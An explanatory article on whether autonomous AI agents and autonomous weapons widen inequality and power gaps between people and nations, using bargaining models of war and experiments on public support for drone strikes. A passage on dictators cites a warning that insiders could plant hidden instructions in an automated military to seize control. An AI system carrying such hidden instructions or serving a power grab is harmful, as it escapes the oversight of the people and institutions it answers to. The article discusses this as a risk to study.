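# Whether autonomous AI widens inequality and power gaps between people and between nations

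## What is claimed and what the terms mean

An autonomous AI actor is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. The term covers AI agents, which are software that plans and acts on a user's behalf, for example by writing code, buying goods or negotiating. It also covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has launched them. Several researchers have argued that such systems will give more power to governments, companies and individuals that are already powerful, because these tend to be the ones that can afford the best systems.

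The best-known version of the argument is about war. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that autonomous weapons make war more likely because an aggressive country can attack without risking its own soldiers, so its leaders face less scrutiny at home. They also describe how a small group might combine surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons to keep control of a society, perhaps permanently, and warn that AI controlled by a few people could mean "the most severe economic and power inequality in human history". MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly warns that very fast AI-driven growth could concentrate power within and between countries. Both works discuss where the technology could lead and do not measure a shift in power that has already happened.

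### Three comparisons

The claim combines three comparisons. The first is between people in the same society, such as the shareholders of a firm that runs AI agents and the staff whose work those agents take over. The second is between rulers and citizens, and concerns how much a government can do against the wishes of most of its people. The third is between states, and concerns whether one country can defeat, outgrow or pressure another.

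A single development can narrow one of these gaps and widen another. Suppose a small country buys thousands of cheap autonomous drones and can now hold off a much larger neighbour. The power gap between the two states shrinks. But the small country's government no longer needs to conscript young people to defend the border, so they lose some of their bargaining power, and the gap between the government and its citizens grows.

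Hendrycks and colleagues concede that weaker states may gain, since the richest countries are not always the most successful at adopting a new military technology. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Agentic Inequality* that public agents that fill in forms and claim benefits could help poorer people most, because paperwork burdens them more. Poorer people could benefit in this way even in a country that rents every agent from a foreign company and depends on that company's goodwill.

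Attempts to reduce one danger from AI can also shift power. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, advanced AI may by default increase the destructive capacity of ordinary people as well as the powerful. A government worried about terrorism might respond by restricting AI to a trusted minority, which would make that minority much stronger relative to everyone else.

### How an autonomous AI actor differs from a tool

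An AI agent receives a goal, such as finding a cheaper supplier, and works out the steps itself. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning it can plan for the situation at hand without knowing in advance how events will turn out.

Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, and Mitchell and colleagues set out five levels according to who controls what. At the lowest level, a program prints what the AI model produces. At the second, the model picks which branch of a program to run, and at the third, it decides how to carry out a function that a person has chosen. At the fourth, the "multi-step agent", people decide only which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when, how and whether to keep going. At the highest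 level, the only one they call "fully autonomous", the system writes and runs new code of its own. An autonomous AI actor, as defined above, need only reach the multi-step level, and a person may still set its goal, watch it work and switch it off.

One person can direct more work when an AI does not need approval for each step. A person can supervise only a handful of negotiations a day if they have to approve every email, but can have hundreds running overnight if they only set the goal. Users can also copy a software agent and run the copies in parallel around the clock, which Hendrycks and colleagues count among its advantages over human labour. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a workforce, but note that very similar agents increasingly repeat each other's output, so the benefit of adding more can fall sharply. A firm with a thousand times the budget may therefore get far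 less than a thousand times the result. Weapons are even harder to multiply, because every drone needs its own body, battery and explosives, even though its guidance software costs almost nothing to copy.

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for the differences in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to autonomous AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality and number. They consider it a new kind of technological divide because of the scale at which users can delegate and because agents can compete with each other directly. For example, if a landlord's agent negotiates better than a tenant's, the tenant pays more rent, whereas neighbours lose nothing when a family buys a better washing machine.

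### Autonomous weapons and remotely piloted drones

The United States adopted the world's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the revised definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator watches and can override still counts as autonomous, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator acts. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

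The boundary is hard to draw in practice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives and the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person chose. On Tan's reading, US policy does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and no reports indicate that the military has deployed one.

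A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person flies from a distance. The pilot is out of danger, but a human still decides when to fire. Official usage often does not distinguish these drones from autonomous weapons. In September 2026, the US defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Department of Defense's 2023 policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also applies to autonomous functions on armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board.

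Most of the evidence on how uncrewed weapons affect decisions about war concerns remotely piloted drones, which the United States has used for strikes since 2001. Autonomous weapons have a much shorter record and were probably first used in battle in 2020. Studies of drones can show what happens when a country's own pilots face no danger, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when a country can attack on a far larger scale. Hendrycks and colleagues note that remotely controlled weapons need human operators, which limits how many a country can use at once, and that an enemy can jam them. A former Pentagon official, writing in War on the Rocks, cites the disruption of remotely piloted systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine as a reason militaries need AI-enabled weapons. Findings about drones may therefore understate how much force autonomous weapons would let a government use.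 They also come from cases in which a pilot could have refused to fire, a possibility that autonomous weapons remove.

### Power and what others can withhold

Power here means the ability to get one's way against resistance, a definition that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Wealth and legal authority can contribute to it, but much of it depends on what other people can withhold.

If a ruler wants to double a tax that most citizens oppose, workers can strike, which leaves less income to tax. Officials can fail to send out the bills, and police can ignore people who don't pay. If protests spread, soldiers can refuse to march against the crowd. All of these people can put the tax in doubt without being rich or even having a vote. If machines do most of the work, send the bills and patrol the streets on the ruler's orders, citizens may have the same savings and legal rights as before,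 but their refusal to cooperate does much less to hinder the ruler.

MacAskill applies this reasoning to dictators, who currently need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon them. Automation would not entirely end a ruler's dependence on other people, since someone has to build and maintain the machines and supply them with chips and electricity. MacAskill warns that insiders, or people at the companies building an automated military, could use hidden instructions to take control of it and seize power themselves. The ability to withhold cooperation might pass from millions of workers and soldiers to a small number of engineers, suppliers and executives. Power would still be highly concentrated, though not necessarily with the ruler who ordered the machines.

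### Absolute gains and relative losses

Inequality is how unevenly people or countries share something, such as income, military strength or access to good agents. It can grow while everyone becomes richer. If AI raises one household's yearly income from $30,000 to $45,000 and another's from $300,000 to $900,000, both make an absolute gain. The poorer household also suffers a relative loss, because the richer one used to have ten times its income and now has twenty times. If both incomes had doubled, the difference in dollars would have doubled too, but the ratio would have stayed at ten.

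With food or medicine, people usually care most about the absolute gain. The relative loss matters more when people compete for something only one of them can have, as with a house in a crowded city, a lawsuit, an election or a disputed border. MacAskill gives an extreme case in which the first country or company to exploit resources in space comes to dominate all the others without fighting them, and perhaps without making any of them worse off in absolute terms.

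A relative gap can widen even if everyone is on the same path. In a toy example of MacAskill's, the size of an economy at time t is E(t) = e^(t^n), where n is greater than 1, so the growth rate keeps rising. Group A follows the same curve as group B but is ahead by a fixed time c. The ratio of A's economy to B's is then e^((t+c)^n − t^n). With n = 2 and c = 1, this is e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. Over that interval, B's economy grows twentyfold. The result depends on growth continuing to accelerate. With ordinary exponential growth, where n = 1, the same lead would keep A's economy at about 2.7 times the size of B's.

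### What AI agents can do in late 2026

How soon any of this could happen depends partly on how much agents can do unaided. A widely cited measure is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates software tasks by how long a human takes to complete them, and the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put this at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the best models at about a human working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal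 adds that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks to test it on. Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

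Models also remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR results in which models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this pattern lasts, agents will first replace people whose work is easy to check, such as many programmers, and employers and governments will need people for judgment somewhat longer.

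### How power might shift

These abilities could widen gaps in power in several separate ways. In war, leaders may use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe, voters and legislatures may do less to restrain them, and more frequent fighting may grow into larger wars. Autonomous weapons may favour states with money and industry, or poorer states that can buy them cheaply. Within a country, a ruler who needs fewer soldiers, police and officials has less reason to keep them satisfied. Income may move from workers to owners as agents take over more work, and people with weak agents may get worse deals from people with strong ones. Countries that lack compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI, may depend on countries that have it, unless they can obtain good models that run on modest hardware.

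## Why leaders may start wars more readily when machines do the fighting

The idea that people hesitate to start wars that will hurt them is much older than AI. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that citizens would be very cautious about war if their government needed their consent, since they would have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. He thought a ruler who treats the state as private property would give up no comforts by going to war, so he could start one for trivial reasons.

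The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps applied similar reasoning to remotely piloted drones in *The Moral Hazard of Drones* (2012). Moral hazard means taking more risks because someone else, or no one on one's own side, would suffer the consequences. A bank may make riskier loans, for instance, if it expects the government to cover its losses. Kaag and Kreps worried that when a strike puts no American in danger, leaders and the public will too easily conclude that they should carry it out because they can.

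Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument about autonomous weapons, and point out that public support tends to fall as a war drags on and casualties rise. Sterbenz and Trager, in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, also expect these weapons to reduce the political and reputational costs of conflict. These have made it harder for leaders who answer directly to the public to pursue war.

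Using machines to fight would make leaders more willing to start wars only if deaths among a country's own soldiers reduce support for its leaders, the leaders care about losing that support, and the machines replace soldiers who would have died. The deaths must also be a large part of what makes war unattractive. Of the burdens of war that Kant listed, machines take over only the fighting, and citizens still have to pay for the weapons and rebuild whatever the enemy destroys.

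### Better weapons and the duty to spare soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that better autonomous weapons make countries more tempted to go to war, because an attacker can replace more of its soldiers with machines. Better technology weakens many other objections to these weapons, such as the risk that a drone will mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect wars to become more frequent, and think this would harm global stability even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. If the new weapons halved civilian deaths per war but tripled the number of wars, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

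Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to keep people on the battlefield, mainly because they think the danger to troops makes it politically impossible for an aggressive country to fight endlessly. They also think human troops can signal that a country means to follow the rules of war, and can make an occupation more humane.

This proposal asks soldiers to risk death partly so that politicians will be more careful. The philosopher Bradley Strawser gives a reason to reject it in *Moral Predators* (2010), a defence of remotely piloted aircraft. He argues that someone who orders another person to pursue a good aim must not expose that person to a lethal risk that doesn't help achieve it. A commander who has a bomb-disposal robot but sends a technician to cut the wires by hand would violate this principle. Strawser considers the worry that drones will make future wars too easy to start, but thinks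 it is too speculative to justify putting soldiers in danger now.

The objection that machines make wars easier to start could also be made against body armour or field hospitals, and few people want soldiers to go without those. But machines differ in degree. Gartzke (2019) notes in *Blood and robots* that earlier inventions protected soldiers but still left them at some risk when they inflicted harm, whereas machines might remove that risk entirely.

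Strawser's principle applies to people pursuing a justified aim, whereas Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry mostly about aggressors. A government could address both concerns by keeping its soldiers out of danger in any war it fights and restraining its leaders in another way, such as a compulsory vote in the legislature. The two positions conflict only if nothing else restrains leaders as well as the danger to soldiers does.

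### A bargaining model of war

A leader who expects fewer losses from war will not necessarily fight more often, because the other side can offer concessions. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because both sides lose something by fighting, there should almost always be a peaceful settlement that both prefer to war. These settlements make up the bargaining range. Explaining a war between rational states requires explaining why they failed to agree on one of them.

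Suppose countries A and B are dividing a territory worth 100 units. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 15 units' worth of lives, money and equipment. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from war, so it accepts any peaceful share of at least 45. B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25, so it will concede up to 75. Any share for A between 45 and 75 leaves both countries better off than fighting.

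Suppose A replaces most of its soldiers with robots and its cost of war falls to 3. Its expected result from war rises to 57, so the smallest share it will accept also rises to 57. B will still concede up to 75. If both governments know these numbers, they have no reason to fight, since both prefer any share between 57 and 75 to war.

But A can now demand more. If it previously held 50 units, it could not credibly threaten to fight for more, because war would have left it with 45. With robots it can expect 57 from war, so B has to give up at least 7 units to keep the peace. If the two countries always settle in the middle of the bargaining range, A's share rises from 60 to 66. Power has shifted from B to A without a war, so a count of wars would miss the change.

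Robots can also protect B. If its cost of war also falls to 3, B can expect 37 from fighting and will concede no more than 63. The middle of the bargaining range is then 60, as it was before either side had robots.

| A's cost of war | B's cost of war | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 57 | 75 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 57 | 63 | 6 |

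The width of the range is the sum of the harm and expense that war would bring to the two countries. When both would suffer little, they have less room for agreement, though some remains.

### When a country does not know its opponent's costs

Suppose B knows that A's losses from fighting would be either 15 or 3, but not which. Perhaps A has bought robots and only A's generals know how well the robots work. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war.

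B can play safe by offering 57, which A accepts whatever its cost, and keep 43. Or B can gamble by offering 45, which A accepts only if its cost is 15. (Assume A accepts if it is indifferent between an offer and war.) B then keeps 55 if A accepts, but expects 25 if they fight.

Let q be the probability B assigns to the higher cost. The gamble gives B an average of 55q + 25(1 − q), which is more than 43 when q is above 0.6. At q = 0.7, the gamble averages 46, so B offers 45 and runs a 30% risk of war. At q = 0.5, it averages only 40, so B offers 57 and there is no war.

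If B's own cost also falls to 3, war leaves it with 37 on average instead of 25, so it loses less from a refusal. The gamble is now worth 55q + 37(1 − q), which is more than 43 when q is above one third. At q = 0.5, B now gambles instead of playing safe, and the chance of war rises from zero to a half, even though B's leaders are no more aggressive and A's possible costs haven't changed.

In Fearon's own version, A makes a demand without knowing B's cost. Suppose that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. B fights if A demands more than 60 plus B's cost, so a larger demand gains A more if B gives in but is more likely to lead to war. If A's own cost is 15, its best demand is 67.5 and the chance of war is 25%. If robots cut A's cost to 3, its best demand rises to 73.5 and the chance of war rises to 45%. Fearon proves that for a broad range of beliefs about B's cost, the risk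 of war is above zero when A's own cost is low enough.

Talking alone does not help the two governments avoid this in the example where B makes the offer. A gets a better offer by claiming that its cost is 3, whether or not this is true, so B learns nothing from the claim. Fearon concludes that countries have to back up their words with something costly, such as mobilising troops or supporting them abroad. Gartzke thinks robots are poorly suited to this, because a country that sends only machines may be very determined or may not care enough about the dispute to risk anything else.

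Gartzke also describes an opposite effect. The value of military machines may be easier to predict than the value a society places on its soldiers' lives, and countries that can anticipate their losses should be able to avoid war by striking a different bargain. This fits the example, where B is tempted to gamble because A's two possible costs are far apart. If B's cost were 3 and it knew that A's was instead either 3 or 4, a successful gamble would gain it only one unit, and B would need to be about 86% sure that A's cost was 4 before taking the risk. On this reasoning, low-cost war is most dangerous while countries are still unsure of each other's costs.

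### When no stable settlement is left

Countries can also disagree about who would win. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such disagreements to become more common, because automated warfare would be unprecedented and governments would find it hard to judge their chances. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.5. If war costs each of them 15, A accepts 55 or more of the 100 at stake and B concedes up to 65, so they can still settle. If war costs each of them only 3, A insists on at least 67 and B concedes no more than 53, so the same disagreement now prevents a settlement.

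Rival governments could in principle share what they know and agree on how a war would probably go, but doing so may give away a military advantage. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced this, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win. Autonomous weapons may create the same difficulty, since an enemy who learns how a drone's software works can look for ways to defeat it.

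Even countries that agree about the odds may be unable to make a stable agreement if striking first is an advantage. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A would win a war for it with probability 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.55 if B did. When war costs each side 15, A has no reason to attack if its share is at least 50, and B has no reason to attack if A's share is at most 70. When war costs each side 3, A needs at least 62, but B has reason to attack if A gets more than 58. Both would still prefer some divisions to war, but under any division at least one of them could do better by attacking first.

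This is a commitment problem, in which both countries would like to keep an agreement but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself, and thinks it more likely aggravates other causes. He considers fear of a rival's future strength a more common cause. German leaders in 1914, for example, were more willing to risk war because Russia's army was growing. A country whose rival is quickly building a robot army might attack for the same reason, since the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later. Powell (2006) also emphasises commitment problems, which he argues may help explain wars that hidden information does not explain well.

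### Leaders who do not bear the cost

Fearon treats each state as a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars. He leaves out the kind of leader that concerned Kant, one who benefits from war while the population suffers the losses, though he says in a footnote that such leaders are probably "very important empirically".

The model can include leaders by treating A's cost as the war's cost to A's leader. If a war costs the country 15 but its leader feels only 3 of that, the leader bargains as if the cost were 3, and the results above hold even without robots. Robots matter if they reduce the part of the cost that the leader does feel, such as public anger over dead soldiers.

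Some leaders may even gain from fighting. Suppose a war would make A's leader more popular, and this is worth 5 units after subtracting all the costs the leader feels. The leader then refuses any share below 65. If B's cost of war is 3, B concedes no more than 63, so no settlement is better than war for both, even when each knows everything about the other. If B's cost is 15, they can still settle on anything from 65 to 75.

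The examples simplify in other ways. Real negotiations usually last more than one round, and countries can stop fighting before one of them has taken everything. Allies may join in, and a government may fight over something minor so that other countries take its threats seriously. The examples also assume that people decide whether to fight, although Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect AI to advise on that decision or trigger the use of force automatically. The numbers are invented, so they illustrate how smaller losses could make war more likely but do not estimate how many more wars there would be.

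### A confrontation over a third country

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to analyse the effect of autonomous weapons when major powers confront each other over a third country, as might happen when one power threatens a small neighbour and another considers defending it. The study is a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published by RAND in July 2026.

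According to one analysis, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving a country's chances of success, lowering the economic costs of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would give US competitors a slightly greater incentive to use force against a third country.

In Fearon's model, these three changes work differently. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and both countries know it, the least A accepts and the most B concedes both rise by 10, so B can still avoid war by conceding more. Lower costs shrink the bargaining range. A large enough political benefit can eliminate it, as in the case of the leader who becomes more popular by fighting. War is therefore hardest to avoid when leaders expect to gain politically.

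RAND recommends that the United States reduce the danger by developing technology that improves its chances of success and makes it cheaper to mobilise, rather than technology that reduces the economic costs of fighting. The aim is to deter attacks by making American commitments more credible. This is also a reply to the argument that riskless war leads to more war, because the same weapons that make attacking more attractive can make a promise to defend an ally more believable. A government might doubt that the United States would send 50,000 soldiers to defend a distant ally, but find it plausible that it would send machines.

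Gartzke's point about weak signals counts against this reply. Soldiers stationed in an allied country show that the defender has something to lose there, and a warehouse of drones is less convincing. Whether machines improve deterrence probably depends on what the attacker doubts. If the attacker thinks help would arrive too late, cheap and fast mobilisation should make the attacker more cautious. If the attacker thinks the defender would give up after serious losses, replacing soldiers with machines could reinforce that belief.

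The RAND study also surveyed Russians about their support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Robotic technology had no significant effect on support, and moral arguments had the most influence. This is evidence, though not very strong, against the idea that people become keener on war when robots do the fighting. The survey is at least three years old and covered one scenario in one country, where people may be reluctant to say what they think about war. The Russian government also depends less on public opinion than an elected one does, so even a large effect on support might not have changed its decisions much.

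### Retaliation and attacks on civilians

A fall in the cost of war from 15 to 3 is plausible only if dead soldiers account for most of the original cost, as they may for a country fighting a much weaker one. But if the enemy has long-range missiles, damage at home could be the largest cost, and robots might reduce the total only from 15 to 13. The least A accepts would then rise only slightly, from 45 to 47. Gartzke adds that leaders would still have to consider international law, their country's standing abroad and the chance that other states will unite against it. He observes that powerful countries already fight weaker opponents more often, partly because they suffer little harm. Robots would mostly strengthen this tendency, widening the gap between strong and weak countries.

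In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that soldiers are permitted to kill each other in war because each is a danger to the other. If one side faces no danger, its use of force starts to resemble policing, and police may not shoot people just for wearing an enemy uniform. Kahn also warned that people who cannot reach a powerful country's soldiers may attack its civilians. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise expect weaker states to turn to terrorism.

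If a country fights with machines and has no soldiers within reach, the weaker side has to choose between attacking non-combatants and losing. Gartzke explains why such attacks could be effective. A country that replaces soldiers with machines has shown that it is sensitive to casualties, and it may care little about the dispute. Destroying its machines achieves little if it can build more, but it might withdraw after losing relatively few people. For example, the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid persuaded President Clinton to pull American forces out of Mogadishu after killing 18 Americans.

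In a war between two robot armies, a country that has lost all its robots can still refuse to surrender, and it can build new ones. The winner may then bomb its factories and, if this is not enough, its population. Gartzke compares this to the Second World War, when Britain and the United States relied on bombers partly to avoid the heavy casualties of trench warfare, and ended up killing very large numbers of civilians. He therefore expects automation to make wars more frequent but less decisive, with more attacks on civilians.

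If leaders and voters foresee attacks on civilians, they may become as cautious as Kant expected, because citizens will again suffer from war. If they don't foresee them, the attacks will come after the war has begun, when people may want revenge more than peace. Gartzke also expects some weaker countries and groups to give in because they are unwilling to target civilians. Fewer people die then, but the stronger country gets its way more often.

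## Whether voters and legislatures restrain leaders less when no soldiers are at risk

Public support for a military operation tends to fall as a country's own soldiers die, a pattern political scientists call casualty aversion. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove much of the restraint on leaders only if casualty aversion outweighs people's other reasons for opposing wars, such as doubts about winning or the deaths of foreign civilians.

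The best-known evidence for casualty aversion is John Mueller's study of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He found that support dropped by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. Support therefore fell as much when casualties rose from 100 to 1,000 as when they rose from 1,000 to 10,000, so each early casualty reduced support more than each later one. On this pattern, machines that halved a country's casualties would preserve only 4 or 5 points of support (15 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 4.5). Machines that kept soldiers out of a war altogether would preserve far more.

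Other researchers doubt that casualties simply reduce public support for war, as Walsh and Schulzke describe in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). James Burk found that public support for the American intervention in Somalia had fallen before the 18 deaths in Mogadishu. He also found that Americans became more willing to fight after the bombing of a Marine barracks in Lebanon. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler concluded that people will accept fairly heavy losses if they expect to win. Deaths can also prolong a war, because some people want to keep fighting so that the soldiers will not have died for nothing.

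Casualties also affect some communities more than others. Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found that places that have lost a disproportionate number of soldiers are less willing to support new wars. Replacing soldiers with machines would spare these communities and make the burden of war more equal, but it would also take away the personal experience that leads them to oppose wars.

Leaders may fear casualties more than voters do. Walsh and Schulzke cite several studies in which policymakers believed the public would not tolerate losses, though surveys gave only mixed support for this belief. In 1995, an American pilot shot down over Bosnia evaded capture for six days, and his rescue became a major media event. Few people paid attention when the United States lost a Predator drone over Bosnia that August. A president who remembers the pilot's rescue might avoid a war that voters would have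 accepted. Using machines instead of soldiers could remove this hesitation, even if voters hardly care which weapons are used.

### Experiments with drones, aircraft and ground troops

Ordinary polls cannot easily separate people's opinion of a weapon from their opinion of the war, so Walsh and Schulzke asked Americans about an invented operation. Participants read a news story about a planned American attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen, from which terrorists had recently tried to bomb an American airliner. Walsh and Schulzke randomly varied whether the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The drone version added that no American personnel would be at risk, and the aircraft version added that the militants probably had no weapons that could attack the planes. Participants then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely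 carry out attack".

Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and again on 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Both groups supported drones and crewed aircraft about equally, and paratroopers slightly less. In the representative group, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and party, the odds of giving a higher rating were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. If half the people who read about drones chose a given rating or higher, about 42% of those who read about paratroopers would do the same. In the online group, the odds were 35% to 37% lower.

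Readers thought American deaths were much more likely with paratroopers than with drones, but the weapon made no difference to how likely they thought success or civilian deaths were. This suggests that soldiers' safety accounts for the extra support for drones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the drone story had told readers that no Americans would be in danger. However, another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments left out this information and produced a similar preference for drones.

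The United States has dominated the air for decades and has rarely lost pilots to enemy fire, so Americans may already see bombing as almost riskless. That could explain the lack of any difference between drones and crewed aircraft. If so, removing the pilot changes little, and autonomous aircraft would change little more. Machines that could take and hold ground would be a bigger change, since they would replace the soldiers whose deaths people expect.

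Americans are also unusually willing to accept losses in fighting al-Qaeda. Walsh and Schulzke expected drones to increase support less for this cause than for others, such as humanitarian interventions or attempts to change a foreign government, and found some evidence for this. The Yemen experiment may therefore understate how much drones help a leader who wants to fight for a less popular cause.

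### Whether people still prefer alternatives

Drones would create moral hazard if people approved unnecessary attacks because fewer soldiers were at risk. Preferring drones to paratroopers is not in itself moral hazard, because it is reasonable to want fewer soldiers to die. Walsh and Schulzke tested for moral hazard with a story about American plans to help Iraqi troops defend an important bridge against militants. As before, the attack involved drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half of the readers learned that the defence secretary had found the decision easy because alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis or flying in more Iraqi soldiers, were unlikely to work, while the other half learned that it had been difficult because the alternatives were likely to work.

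People who read about a drone strike cared about the alternatives almost as much as everyone else did. If drones created moral hazard, these people would have cared less. Good alternatives reduced the odds of stronger support by about 49% for drones, 37% for aircraft and 55% for ground troops. With fewer than 400 people in each group, the difference between drones and ground troops is well within the margin of error.

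Walsh and Schulzke conclude that critics have overstated the danger of moral hazard, at least in American public opinion. But in their story, both named alternatives left Iraqis fighting over the bridge. The experiment therefore shows that Americans would rather have someone else fight if that would work, not that they would choose negotiation over a drone strike. It also sets a demanding standard for moral hazard, since drones could make people somewhat more willing to use force without making them indifferent to alternatives.

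In *Prone to Drone*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Shelby concludes instead that drones make it easier to engage in conflict. In a series of experiments that varied the amount and type of risk, people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and supported military force more as a result.

### What people infer from the choice of weapon

A story about paratroopers can change more than the number of soldiers a reader expects to die. The reader might also assume that the government sends people only when the target is very important, or that the operation will last longer. Leaders may also choose drones for places where ground troops would be in particular danger, and readers may guess this. If so, two groups who read about different weapons also imagine different conflicts, and the experiment mixes the effect of expected deaths with the effect of these other assumptions.

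McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated and extended the earlier design in three experiments. They led readers to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops, so that readers would not infer anything about the enemy or the government's plans from the choice. Support no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

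This is a serious correction, and one of its two authors also ran the original experiments. It suggests that soldiers' safety alone adds little or nothing to support for an attack. A president who announces a drone strike might still gain a few points, because real voters can draw the conclusions that the experiment ruled out. But this gain might not last if machines became the normal way to fight. Once a country uses machines in every conflict, voters can no longer infer anything about a particular conflict from their use.

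### Surveys in Italy, Poland and Germany

Most research on the subject has been about Americans, whose views may reflect the Vietnam War and the attacks of September 2001. In *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) gave the Yemen story to 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022, changed so that each person's own country was planning the attack. They also separated the weapon from the reminder about soldiers' safety, two things the American version had combined.

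Average support for an attack was 3.77 out of 7 with paratroopers and 4.00 with drones. When people also read that drones would put none of the country's soldiers at risk, support was 4.06. This reminder reduced their rating of how likely soldiers were to die, from 3.99 to 3.46, but hardly made them more willing to attack. The overall difference between drones and paratroopers came mostly from Poland and one of the two Italian surveys. In Germany it was not statistically significant.

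Information about civilians affected support more than replacing paratroopers with drones, which had raised it by only 0.11 standard deviations. Support fell by about 0.27 standard deviations when people read that drone strikes had often killed civilians as well as the intended targets, and by 0.23 when they read that the targets behaved like terrorists but might not be confirmed terrorists. An experiment by Walsh with 1,248 Americans gave a similar result. Participants supported a raid that would cause about 25 American military casualties less than a drone strike that would cause none, but they supported a drone strike that would kill civilians even less than the raid.

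The public can object to a war even when no soldiers are at risk. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* reports a March 2021 survey in which people judged strikes partly by their purpose and by whether other countries help to constrain them. But civilian deaths restrain a leader only if voters hear about them. A government has to tell families when its soldiers die, but it may not even know whom it has killed in a remote part of Yemen.

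RAND's survey of Russians found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for an intervention, but this result is also consistent with a small effect. These surveys all measure opinions about a plan, so they don't show how people would react to the third year of a war between robots. Mueller measured how support fell over several years as people learned of actual deaths. Without that decline, a war that voters mildly supported at the start could continue for much longer. Machines may therefore do more to prolong wars than to make people approve of starting them.

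### How presidents have used drones

Surveys of voters also do not measure what leaders do. In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, Macdonald and Schneider (2017) used the verbs-in-context system, a method of analysing language, to measure the attitudes of George W. Bush and Barack Obama to risk during the war in Afghanistan. They explain in *How Will Trump Wage War?* that Obama was more averse to risk and relied heavily on drones, while Bush was more willing to use crewed aircraft and other conventional forces. Drone strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan rose from around 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

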